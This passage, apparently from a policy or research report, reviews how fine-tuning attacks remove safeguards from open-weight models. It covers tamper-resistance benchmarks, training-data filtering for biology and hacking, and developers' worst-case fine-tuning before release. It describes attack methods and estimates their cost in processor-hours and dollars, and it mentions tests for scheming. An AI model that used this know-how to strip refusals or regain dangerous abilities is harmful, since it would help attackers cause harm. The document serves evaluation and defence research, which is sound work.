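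The team tried 40 different settings for every combination of model and attack. They scored the answers with StrongREJECT, which rates from 0 to 1 how willingly, specifically and convincingly a model answers harmful requests. They reported the most harmful result among the settings where the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge and reasoning exam.

That last condition excludes attacks that severely damage the model's abilities. With no limit on lost ability, the attack with the highest harmfulness score cut the exam accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, from 59 to 18 percent. The resulting model would agree to almost any request, but its answers would probably be of little use.

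Even with the limit, at least one attack raised every model above 0.74. The published defences fared as follows:

- CRL, which trains a model to keep its internal activity on harmful and harmless requests far apart, helped against accidental damage. After harmless fine-tuning its average score was 0.26, against 0.35 for the undefended model. Under malicious attacks both averaged 0.85.
- TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12. But its exam accuracy was 18 percent before anyone attacked it, compared with about 45 percent for the undefended model. Some of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, and allowing for this raised its accuracy only to 24 percent.
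- The other three did not reliably reduce harmfulness after tampering.

A single ranking of defences can mislead. CRL, for example, is a reasonable choice for a developer worried about careless customers but almost useless against malicious ones. Rankings of attacks also vary between models. One method produced the highest score on 14 of the 21 models, so a tester who used only that method would have underestimated the danger of the other seven.

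The results also depended on the starting model. Training Qwen3 models to act as assistants seemed to make them slightly more resistant to tampering. Under malicious attack, Qwen3-4B's harmfulness score averaged 0.76 with this training and 0.84 without it. In the Llama 3 family, the assistants scored higher than the versions without this training. They refused about as often but gave better answers when they complied. The score depends on both a model's willingness to comply and the quality of its answers, so a higher score doesn't always mean a weaker safeguard.

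Hossain and colleagues then built seven defences and applied each to three models of about 8 billion parameters. None resisted the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. On two of the models, four of the defences left the average score under attack within 0.04 of the undefended model's. Two others, CTRL and T-Vaccine, reduced the Llama models' exam accuracy from around 40 percent to below 10 percent, and malicious attacks still produced average scores of at least 0.70. Ordinary training on the same data as CTRL caused a similar drop in accuracy, so the data or settings may be at fault rather than the defence itself.

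The clearest reversal came from changing the attack budget. Hossain and colleagues tried a weak attack with at most 64 steps and only 2 percent harmful examples. A defence called Booster, after some tuning, cut the harmfulness score of a Qwen3-8B model under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength version of the same attack, every harmfulness score in this comparison was 0.82 or higher.

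Allowing 40 attempts per attack is generous to an amateur who will give up after one failure, but not to a competent group that shares its results.

Most of the tested models had 8 billion parameters or fewer. The team ran a shorter check on two larger undefended models and found no sign that size helps. Under an attack with 64 harmful examples, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion version. The team tested only refusals, so the results don't apply to data filtering.

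Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, likewise found published defences vulnerable to simple attacks.

### How the scoring changes the winner

TamperBench's results also depend a little on which judge scores the answers. Its main judge, a language model following a scoring guide, gave CRL and the undefended model the same average of 0.85 under malicious attack. A second judge, trained to imitate such scores, gave CRL 0.70 and the undefended model 0.76. That difference is too small to justify releasing a dangerous model, but it is enough to change a paper's reported result from "no effect" to "modest improvement".

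A bigger change comes from combining safety and usefulness in one number. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, tested models every 100 steps during a 500-step attack. At each point t they multiplied a safety score by a capability score,

T(t) = S(t) · C(t),

and then took the area under the resulting curve. S is the share of WMDP biology questions the model gets wrong, and C is its average accuracy on three general exams. Multiplying them punishes lopsided models. A model with 0.9 for safety and 0.1 for capability gets 0.09, while one with 0.6 for both gets 0.36.

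TAR came last of 11 models on this measure, scoring 0.145, while an undefended Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.316. TAR's safety score over the whole attack was high, at 0.917, because the model could hardly answer anything. Its capability score was 0.144.

The product has its own drawback, because it counts all lost capability against the defence. A model that was already poor at release is worse for honest users, while one that loses capability only when someone trains it on harmful data is worse for the attacker, which is what some defences aim for. A developer therefore needs separate usefulness scores from before and after the attack. Dahlgren and Muhamed also used only 100 questions per exam, so small gaps in their ranking mean little.

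### Why defences erode

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, offer a general explanation for these failures. They reviewed 15 defences and found two strategies. "Anchoring" tries to stop harmful fine-tuning from working, and "self-destruction" lets it work but tries to ruin the model's general ability in the process. Underneath, they identified four ways of preparing for an attacker:

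- Train the model so that it stays safe when its weights or internal activity change by a limited amount.
- Scramble the internal activity that harmful answers rely on.
- Simulate a short attack and train the model to come out of it safe, as TAR does, or useless.
- Link harmful learning to ordinary ability, so that improving one damages the other.

All four depend on the attacker staying within assumed limits. The developer chooses how large a change to allow for, or how many steps to simulate, and then publishes the weights. An attacker who keeps training can move the weights beyond the range the developer prepared for. The developer can't respond by training for longer, because the attacker chooses a training budget after seeing the finished model.

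To test this, Zloczower and colleagues applied six of the defences to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They attacked each defended model at three training speeds, for 72 runs in total, and did the same to undefended copies. Each attack trained the model on 9,000 harmful examples three times, which took 3,375 steps. The team measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 points along the way.

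In all 72 runs, the defended model was more harmful at the end than at release. The increase averaged 0.372 on the StrongREJECT scale, but the smallest was only 0.022. On Llama 3.1 at the highest training speed, the defences made practically no difference. After three passes through the data, the six defended models scored between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model scored 0.528.

The safeguards often didn't slow the tampering much either. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the training data, over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model.

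One combination did resist the attack. A defence called VAA kept the harmfulness score of a model named Zephyr at or below 0.069 throughout. But even before the attack, the protected Zephyr scored 0.425 for general ability, compared with 0.664 for the original, so its users would have lost much of the model's usefulness. With VAA on Qwen3-8B, harmfulness rose to 0.363 and then fell back to 0.241, while general ability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255. This was a partial success for the defence, because the attacker got a more harmful model but also a much less capable one.

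The explanation fits these results, though the experiment doesn't prove it. Zloczower and colleagues measured how the models' behaviour changed, but didn't show that each defence failed because its weights had left a protected region. They ran each attack once, on one dataset, and tested none of the defences that rely mainly on scrambling internal activity. Their longest attack also had a fixed number of steps, so they can't say whether VAA would protect Zephyr for 10,000 steps.

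### What a passed test is worth

Qi and colleagues compare durable safeguards to burglar-resistant safes. A safe with a TL-15 rating has withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, and a bank can use that rating to decide how often a guard should check the safe. A passed tampering test likewise shows only that the model resisted the attacks tested, at the budget tested. It doesn't show that the model would resist a longer attack, a combination of attacks or a new method. Once the weights are published, nobody can interrupt an attacker, who can keep working for as long as he likes.

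Casper and colleagues, cited by Hossain and colleagues, observe that inventors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers find that the best defences withstand several hundred. The inventors needn't have been dishonest, since people who have spent months building a defence know best the attacks they built it for. Tamirisa and colleagues added new attacks as they discovered ones that broke early versions of TAR, but still missed settings that Qi and colleagues found.

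A credible tampering test would use independent attackers with full access to the weights, and preferably a reward for breaking the safeguard. They should choose attacks the developer hasn't seen. The developer should publish the worst and average results, the model's usefulness before and after the attack, and the results for an undefended copy.

The developer should also fix the budget before testing starts, so that nobody can stop when the results look good. The budget should be based on the attacker named in the safety claim and cover the number of attempts as well as training steps. Testers should then continue well past it. Zloczower and colleagues repeat standard advice from an older branch of security research, that testers should check that doubling the length of an attack doesn't make it more successful. If harmfulness is still climbing when the budget runs out, the developer has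 learned roughly how long the safeguard lasts, which may not be long enough.

Testers also need to repeat each attack more times than most studies can manage. If an attack fails ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Getting that upper bound below 5 percent takes about 60 failures in a row. Attackers can repeat the attack too, so even a 5 percent success rate would give them a working attack after 20 attempts on average.

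Finally, testers should repeat the whole exercise as new attacks appear. A bad result is useful even after release, because defenders can learn what to prepare for and the developer can avoid relying on the same safeguard for a stronger model.

No defence in these studies has passed a test like this. Until one does, a developer should assume that a capable attacker can remove any safeguard added after training, and assess how dangerous the model would be without it.

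## Training experiments that leave dangerous knowledge out

Data filtering aims to leave a model with little dangerous knowledge, even if an attacker removes every safeguard added after training, by keeping dangerous material out of the training data. The most detailed public evidence comes from a 2025 study of biology filtering in small models. In late 2026, two Chinese companies said they had filtered hacking material out of the training data for far larger models, and one of them published a before-and-after score.

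### Why ignorance should outlast refusal

If a model has dangerous knowledge but refuses to share it, an attacker can train it to stop refusing with examples that don't contain that knowledge. If the model never learned it, the attacker has to find the missing material, check that it is correct and train the model on enough of it.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that found fine-tuning usually puts a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and rarely changes the abilities themselves. A little more training can then restore an ability that seemed to be gone. This would explain why unlearning methods do well in their first tests but badly under attack.

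If this explanation is right, a filtered model should not gain dangerous knowledge from fine-tuning on unrelated text, even though such fine-tuning restored the knowledge that TAR had hidden.

### Filtering biology out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues work at the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same data. Their filter works in two stages:

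1. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on subjects close to biological weapons. Software then searched every training document for those terms. About 92 percent of the documents in the main phase of training contained fewer than two of them and passed without further checks.
2. A small classifier read each of the remaining documents and estimated how likely it was to be dangerous. The team had trained this classifier on 198,184 examples, including biothreat-related papers, ordinary biology and general text. It removed documents that scored above a set threshold.

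The first stage takes little computation because it only looks up words. The classifier used less than 1 percent as much computation as training the model, so the computation required is a weak reason to skip the filter.

For the models described as filtered, the team relied mostly on the keyword search, the cruder first stage. In the main training phase, which covered 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), it removed every document the search had flagged, or 8.4 percent of the total. A final phase of 50 billion tokens contained more instructional and specialised text. For the "strong filter" model, the team again removed all the flagged documents. For the "weak filter" model, it used the classifier in this phase, which approved nearly half of the flagged documents. The team deliberately erred on the side of removing too much.

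For comparison, they protected unfiltered models with circuit breaking, one of the strongest existing defences. It trains a model so that harmful text produces internal activity unrelated to what it would normally produce, while the model processes harmless text as before. A second version also deliberately disturbs the model's internal activity during training. The team left out TAR, the defence trained against simulated attacks, because it was resource-intensive, delicate and already known to perform poorly.

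### Checking that the knowledge is missing

The team measured knowledge with the biology questions in WMDP and stopped training when the unfiltered model got about half of them right. But a model could score almost as well without knowing any biology, because always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing.

O'Brien and colleagues therefore made two stricter versions. For the first, they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. For the second, they used 1,076 questions and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer without showing it the other options, so it couldn't compare them and eliminate the odd ones.

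The filtered models scored at about the level of chance on the second version. On the first, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, as intended, but circuit breaking lowered the score further. Neither defence did much damage to general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension, which is a large improvement on TAR. This doesn't rule out subtler losses, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much data could affect a model in ways that standard exams miss.

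### Trying to put the knowledge back

The harmless fine-tuning test came out as predicted. When the team trained the models on Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology didn't change. This is probably the best evidence in the study that the filtered models lacked the knowledge.

The team then trained each model twice through the full set of biothreat-related documents, which took up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. They ran this attack four times, twice adjusting all the weights and twice adjusting a small set of added ones. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as the models with circuit breaking.

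Other attacks exposed gaps, and circuit breaking covered some of them:

| Attack | Filtering alone | Circuit breaking alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on biothreat-related text | Resists up to 10,000 steps | Fails much sooner | Similar to filtering, perhaps slightly better |
| 16 solved questions in the prompt | Some protection | More protection | Resists |
| Altering internal activity (latent-space attack) | Fails on multiple choice, holds when options are hidden | Stronger on multiple choice, weaker when options are hidden | More resistant than either alone |
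| Passage containing the answer in the prompt | Fails | Resists | Resists |
| The same passage, after fine-tuning | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The latent-space attack was surprisingly effective at raising the filtered models' multiple-choice scores. O'Brien and colleagues used 32 sample questions to find a disturbance to the model's internal activity that would make it answer correctly, then tried it on new questions. They suspect that the attack taught the models to guess better from the options, since it failed when the options were hidden. That is plausible, because a model that had recovered the facts should have improved on both versions. But the version with hidden options is also harder, so it might not reveal some partial knowledge.

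Passages in the prompt are a more practical problem. The team took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers and had Claude write a question about each, meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract but trivial with it. The filtered models had lost the facts, but they could still read the abstracts and answered well when given them.

That alone doesn't mean the models help an attacker much. A non-expert who can find the right abstract and get the answer from it doesn't need a model. O'Brien and colleagues make the same point about models that search the web. The point is less reassuring for stronger models, which can find and combine dozens of papers that a novice could neither locate nor understand. A test with the answer in a single paragraph doesn't measure that ability.

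Teaching the models false biology also gave no convincing benefit over filtering alone. The team had Claude rewrite the dangerous documents with errors in them, and mixed the results into the final training phase. This seemed to slow later attacks slightly, but it often raised the filtered models' scores. The rewritten text may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

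### What the attack would cost

Resistance to 10,000 steps sounds like a lot until one works out the bill. A common rule of thumb puts the computation needed to train a model at six operations per parameter for every token. For this attack that gives

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations.

A single processor sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in about 31,000 seconds, or nearly nine hours. O'Brien and colleagues report about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, which is 34 processor-hours. It is unclear from their wording whether this covers one attack or all four, but 34 processor-hours would cost only about $100 at an assumed rent of $3 each, so the difference hardly matters.

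The attack also used about 1/1,800 as many tokens as the original training. At the speed assumed above, someone could run the attack for a hundred times as long for less than $3,000. The experiment therefore provides very little evidence about what an attacker with that much money could do. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands.

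O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker's main difficulty will be getting the data. The developers of WMDP spent over $200,000 on its datasets and questions, which contain only fairly harmless substitutes for dangerous knowledge. Collecting the dangerous material itself would require experts and might cost tens of thousands of dollars or more. But O'Brien and colleagues haven't measured how the quality of an attacker's data affects the result, and they say the relationship is poorly understood.

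An attacker could also get training data more cheaply than by commissioning experts. A filter removes text that the developer had already collected, mostly from the public web, so an attacker can look for the same text. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents they removed but published their filtering code. If those documents were of average length, the ones removed from the main training phase total roughly 42 billion tokens. Training the small model on all of them would take about 1,200 processor-hours, or $3,600 at the same rental rate. The study doesn't show whether that would restore all the missing knowledge, since a model trained on material late may learn it differently from one trained on it throughout.

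An attacker could also use an unfiltered model. An older open-weight model can write training examples that a filtered model lacks the knowledge to write, up to the limit of the older model's own knowledge. Filtering a new model therefore protects best when no public model already has the knowledge being removed.

This suggests that filtering should stop or delay someone who has a computer and some fine-tuning skill but knows little biology, because they may not be able to tell good training data from bad. A state laboratory employs people who know the subject, so it could choose the data well but would also need the model less. The worrying case is a skilled group that retrains the model and then uploads either the new weights or the training data for others to use.

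### How far the result carries

The inventors ran these tests themselves, as with the early tests of TAR, which later looked too optimistic. They did only four fine-tuning runs, and a better attack may exist. But the team published the models, so anyone can try to break them, and the advantage over circuit breaking was large enough that it is unlikely to be luck.

The models were also too weak to compete with other open models of their size. They were trained on 550 billion tokens and had no training as chat assistants. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk about this line of research, Casper calls the study a proof of concept. He describes the relationship between training data and later abilities as "pretty spooky", and says it is hard to filter data at scale without either missing dangerous documents or losing good ones.

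Missed documents matter more as training sets grow. If one token in a thousand is dangerous and a filter finds 95 percent of them, 27.5 million dangerous tokens would remain in a training set of 550 billion. In a set of 20 trillion, the same filter would miss a billion, more than three times as many as O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their models. Only experiments at several sizes could show how much stricter the filter for a large model needs to be.

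Anthropic's researchers (Chen and others, 2025) also tried filtering. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, they found that it reduced harmful capabilities while maintaining beneficial ones. That makes it less likely that O'Brien's team separated the two cleanly only because of a quirk in their setup. However, an open-weight developer needs to know both how low a model's score for harmful capabilities is before an attack and how quickly it rises when someone retrains the model.

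The Institute ranks filtering and audits with full access to a model among the most important techniques for managing open weights. It helped run the Deep Ignorance study, so its endorsement is not independent. It also noted that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta had reported looking into filtering but had not published their methods or how well they worked.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* from Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, presented the model as the company's most capable open-weight model. It described the model as being in the 3-trillion-parameter class, which is more than 400 times the size of the Deep Ignorance models. The Indian Express reported that the company had reduced the model's hacking ability and planned to publish the weights by 4 November.

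Moonshot had noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as training progressed. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traced this to security material in the general data used midway through training, and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning that followed, where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for its successes. Moonshot removed security-related data from both stages and kept the general programming tasks.

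It then compared the model with a version trained without the removal. Each model had to write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the software's protections switched on. Each model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. An attack worked if it made the program run code of the attacker's choice, and a model succeeded if at least one of three attempts worked.

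The unfiltered version succeeded on 90.5 percent of the tasks and the filtered one on 81.0 percent. Filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19.0 percent, but the filtered model still succeeded about nine tenths as often as the unfiltered one. It also did better than its predecessor, Kimi K3. An attacker cares mostly about the successes, because he can move on to another target when an attack fails.

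A user can also try again. If all tasks were equally hard and attempts were independent, the filtered model would succeed on about 43 percent of attempts. Its chance of succeeding at least once would rise to 89 percent with four attempts and 94 percent with five, so one or two extra tries would cancel the effect of the filtering. Real tasks differ in difficulty, and the filtered model may never succeed at some of them, no matter how many times it tries. Moonshot could settle this by publishing results for 10 or 50 attempts.

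Another reason the size of the effect is uncertain is that neither The Indian Express nor Maier gives the number of tasks. The smallest set that would produce both percentages has 21 tasks, with the two versions solving 17 and 19. A difference of two tasks out of 21 could easily be luck, though the real set may be much larger.

The Indian Express noted that nobody had independently verified the results. NIST, the American standards institute, reports that US and UK government testers examined Kimi K3, but that was before the filtering. Anyone with the weights of K3.1 Pro can measure how well it hacks, but they can't check how much the filtering contributed unless Moonshot also lets them test the unfiltered version.

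Moonshot's comparison also doesn't cover retraining. An attacker would start from 81 percent and have only 9.5 points to regain. Under the rule given earlier, fine-tuning a 3-trillion-parameter model on 300 million tokens would take at most 3,750 processor-hours, or about $11,000 at $3 an hour. Both figures would be lower if the model used only part of its network for each token, as Kimi K3 did. Fine-tuning a model this size takes skill because many processors must work together, but a criminal group could afford the cost.

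Moonshot appears to have filtered later in training than O'Brien's team did. Maier infers that K3.1 Pro uses the same base model as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, K3.1 Pro kept whatever the base model had learned about hacking, and Moonshot mainly chose not to develop that knowledge further. This is a weaker measure than filtering from the start, and its weak result isn't a fair test of that approach.

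### What Tencent left out of Hy4

Tencent released the AI model Hy4 on 4 November 2026. Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* reports that the company filtered out training data on writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), reverse engineering and penetration testing. Tencent kept defensive material, such as how to identify software flaws and help fix them.

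The skills used to attack and defend computer systems are hard to separate. Finding a flaw is the first step in exploiting it. Penetration testers attack systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses before criminals do. Defenders analyse malicious software by reverse engineering it, which means working out what a program does without its source code. A model that had never learned the skill would have been less useful to Hugging Face when the company investigated the attack on its servers.

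Sunil and Baptista, in a longer version of the Reuters story, report that Tencent's own security specialists found no sign that Hy4 posed higher risks in helping users break into software, though it isn't clear what those risks were compared with. Tencent also said that the model couldn't meaningfully make harmful biological experiments easier. Neither article gives a score for a version trained on the excluded material, so they don't show whether the exclusions made Hy4 worse at hacking or whether its hacking ability would have been modest anyway.

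Tencent (2026) said at launch that it would publish the weights and system cards, which describe a model's testing, in the coming days. A useful card would include how much data the company removed, at which stage of training, and what happened when testers tried to teach the model the removed material.

### Is biology easier to filter than hacking?

People who work on filtering often expect it to work better for biology than for hacking. A fact such as which mutation lets a virus spread through the air appears in a small number of specialised papers, so if a developer removes them, it probably won't appear elsewhere in the training data. Exploiting a software flaw depends on more widespread knowledge, such as how software uses memory, how to read unfamiliar code and how to find out why something crashes. Every good programmer learns these things, so a developer can't remove them without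 ruining the model for ordinary coding.

The published results fit this. Filtering left the small models at about chance on one test of dangerous biology, while K3.1 Pro kept most of its hacking ability. But the two experiments differ in almost every other way. The biology experiment used small models filtered from the start and tested their knowledge of facts, while the hacking experiment used a huge model filtered late and tested whether it could produce finished work. A fairer comparison would filter both subjects out of the same model from the start, with equal care, and test both knowledge and practical ability.

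Biology might look worse in such a comparison. Making a dangerous pathogen also takes general skills that WMDP's questions don't measure, such as planning an experiment and working out why it failed. Harmless biology teaches those skills, and O'Brien and colleagues aimed to keep harmless biology in their models, so there is no reason to expect filtering to remove the skills.

Filtering does less against tendencies such as toxicity, and they suggest this is because being rude takes no special facts. In their view, filtering works when an ability depends on precise information from a small part of the training data. Some hacking depends on such information, for instance the details of a particular flaw in a particular program, but general skill at writing exploits mostly doesn't.

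Retraining may also be easier for hacking than for biology. An attacker who wants to restore missing biology knowledge needs correct texts, and checking a doubtful claim may take a laboratory and weeks of work. For hacking, he can download old versions of programs with publicly known flaws, let the model attack them, and reward it whenever an attack works, which a computer can check in seconds. This is close to the kind of practice that Moonshot removed, and rebuilding it takes engineering skill but little secret knowledge. The data shortage that O'Brien and colleagues hope will slow attackers may hardly exist for hacking.

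### Could a clever model work it out again?

A deeper objection is that a model that reasons well enough doesn't need to have read the dangerous documents. Experts worked out their contents from more basic knowledge and experiments, and a model with the same basic knowledge might do so again. On this view, filtering works on today's small models because they mostly recall what they were trained on, and it will become less useful as models get better at reasoning.

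The risk that a model will work out knowledge left out of its training depends on the subject. A model that knows enough mathematics can reconstruct a deleted proof by reasoning alone. Much of hacking is similar, because a program's behaviour follows from its code and the model can run the program to test its ideas. Biology depends more on facts that nobody could have predicted. Without experimental results, a model can't work out which of several hundred plausible mutations makes a virus more infectious. It can narrow the list, though, and a user with a laboratory could test the best candidates.

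The model also may not need to derive all of the missing knowledge itself. A filter never removes every trace of a subject, and ordinary papers will mention related methods, failed approaches and similar organisms. A model that reasons well can combine these details. If harmless documents together imply a dangerous conclusion, a classifier that checks them one at a time won't flag them.

The Deep Ignorance experiments can't show whether a capable model could rederive the knowledge left out of its training. Their models were too small to reason at length, and the team tested them by comparing the probabilities of short answers. Moonshot found that a model with strong programming skills still wrote working attacks with its security training removed. This result is equally consistent with the model rederiving the methods and with the base model having learned hacking earlier.

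A developer could separate the two explanations by filtering a strong model's training data from the start, then testing the model with more and more time to think. Its score on dangerous questions should stay low however long it thinks if it merely lacks facts, but should climb if it is working them out. The developer should then repeat the test with web search available and laboratory results in the prompt, because an attacker will have web search and may have laboratory results.

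## Developers' worst-case tests before release

A developer that filters its training data or trains its model to refuse still has to find out what an attacker could get from the finished weights. The most direct way is to attack the model before release. In worst-case fine-tuning, a developer trains a copy of its model to be as dangerous as possible and measures the result. OpenAI did this in 2025 before releasing gpt-oss-120b, and Thinking Machines ran a milder version in 2026 before releasing its Inkling models.

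### Assuming that the refusals are gone

Developers of earlier open-weight models often estimated possible harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this tests the model as released, while a determined attacker will modify it first.

A worst-case test assumes that attackers can remove a model's refusals. The developer removes them from a copy of the model, trains the copy further on a dangerous subject and gives it useful tools. It then compares the copy's scores with a level it considers unacceptable, or with the scores of models that anyone can already download. If the most dangerous copy the developer can build stays below that level, copies built by attackers with less money and skill should stay below it too. This reasoning holds only if the developer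 tried harder than the attackers will.

### How OpenAI attacked gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI assumed an attacker who knows machine learning well, can collect specialised training data and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but can't train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

The team tested biology and cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, the third danger that OpenAI tracks, because gpt-oss was far from the worrying level, which OpenAI calls "High", and a little fine-tuning was unlikely to change that. In biology, a model reaches High when it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere.

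All the main training used reinforcement learning. The team first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without lowering its score on a hard science exam. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and to answer expert questions. They also had o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, insert errors into laboratory procedures for gpt-oss to find.

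For cybersecurity, the model practised on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a contestant breaks into a program or system to recover hidden text. It had standard hacking tools and a browser that blocked sites with published solutions.

The team compared the results with those of o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High, and of three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The team did not fine-tune the open-weight models or give them the same tools, so it underestimated the worst that attackers could do with them. This error was on the cautious side, because it made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison.

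### What OpenAI found

The main biology results were as follows.

| Test | Expert benchmark | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against that benchmark | Against o3 | Against the other open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written answers on the stages of making a biological threat | about 20% | Above | Below | No clear difference |
| Obscure practical knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | Below | 1 point above | About equal to Kimi K2 |
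| ProtocolQA: finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| TroubleshootingBench: finding errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | Below | Below | Significantly above all three |

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

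Small differences in these results are not reliable. Wallace and colleagues put gpt-oss one point ahead of o3 on practical knowledge, while OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts o3 ahead. The two documents report results for slightly different versions of gpt-oss.

The hacking practice achieved little. The model's gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and it still scored 3 points below o3, according to the model card. No model completed any of the five simulated network attacks unaided. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly, misusing its tools or abandoning a promising approach too soon.

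They also estimated what persistence could achieve, by fitting this curve to the results:

share solved within k tries = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α).

Here p is the chance that one try succeeds, and α accounts for how repeated tries tend to fail in the same way. The tries are independent when α is 1, and each extra try helps less as α gets smaller. By this estimate, the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional set.

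OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's training data, roughly halving the amount of some biology data. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this reduction, and found no clear difference in biology. Casper and colleagues cite this as a case where filtering was ineffective, but it is a weak test because a model trained on half the documents on a subject can still learn most of what they contain. O'Brien's team, by contrast, removed nearly every document their search had flagged.

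Wallace and colleagues conclude that releasing gpt-oss may add some new capabilities relevant to biological threats but "does not significantly advance frontier capabilities in biorisk". They found every model they evaluated to be meaningfully below the High level in cybersecurity. They consider the marginal risk small, but warn that their results are noisy and that developers should also consider absolute risk, because small additions could accumulate. Zhang reports only that the release could add new biological capabilities, which makes the conclusion sound more alarming than it was.

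### The outside reviewers

Three outside reviewers examined OpenAI's method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers marked as urgent. It strengthened its method by adding training data on debugging laboratory procedures and creating a new test from procedures that weren't online.

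One recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA on the grounds that it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly, but OpenAI declined. METR (2025) considered the test especially important. OpenAI's o3 had beaten the expert benchmark on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. METR also described o3 as close to the High level. A fine-tuned model that performs about as well as o3 on some tests therefore has a small margin of safety, even if it is below the High threshold.

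Outsiders can't tell how close the fine-tuned model came to OpenAI's High capability level. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it shared neither the thresholds nor the reasons for them. Its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High. METR could check whether the tests were sensible, but not whether the scores justified that conclusion.

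OpenAI also narrowed the review by accepting only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days and by not asking METR whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account of the review. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between an early draft of the study and the published version. METR says its conclusions did not change.

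### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

Thinking Machines released Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small in July 2026. Neither was among the most capable models available, so the company mainly asked whether releasing them would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It also considered whether their ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising them, would make harmful capabilities easier to use.

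Thinking Machines' own tests covered weapons and hacking, harmful requests more generally, and harmful prompts paired with harmless lookalikes in 17 languages. The company reports that both models performed in line with other open-weight models.

Four outside organisations then tested Inkling before release:

- Scale AI looked for general misuse.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including those about suicide and eating disorders.
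- FAR.AI tried to bring out dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model recognised tests.

Thinking Machines says the testers found no capability that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open models allow or, "where relevant", did not find the safeguards meaningfully weaker than those of other open models. The second finding is poor evidence that the model is safe to publish, since anyone can remove an open model's refusals. In its summary, the company doesn't say which finding applies to which tester.

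Thinking Machines recognised that refusals can be removed, so it also trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated its weapons and hacking tests on them. These versions gave no new uplift and remained comparable to existing open models. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

Thinking Machines' attack was weaker than OpenAI's. OpenAI removed the refusals and then trained the model to be better at biology and hacking, whereas Thinking Machines describes training its models only to comply. Its test measures what the released model can already do, which matters for an attacker who downloads an uncensored copy, but not what a well-funded team could add with further training.

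The company's account also omits details that readers would need to check the conclusion. It gives no scores, question counts or margins of error, and it doesn't name the comparison models or state how much computing power the fine-tuning used. The conclusion may well still be right, especially for a model that trails the best open ones.

### When "no material difference" means something

Both companies relied partly on the claim that their model was not much more dangerous than public ones. A comparison that finds no significant difference doesn't prove this, because a small test can easily miss a large difference.

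Suppose a new model answers 52 percent of 200 dangerous biology questions correctly, and an existing model answers 50 percent of another 200. The 95 percent interval for the gap is

2 ± 1.96 × 100 × √(0.52 × 0.48/200 + 0.50 × 0.50/200) ≈ 2 ± 9.8 points.

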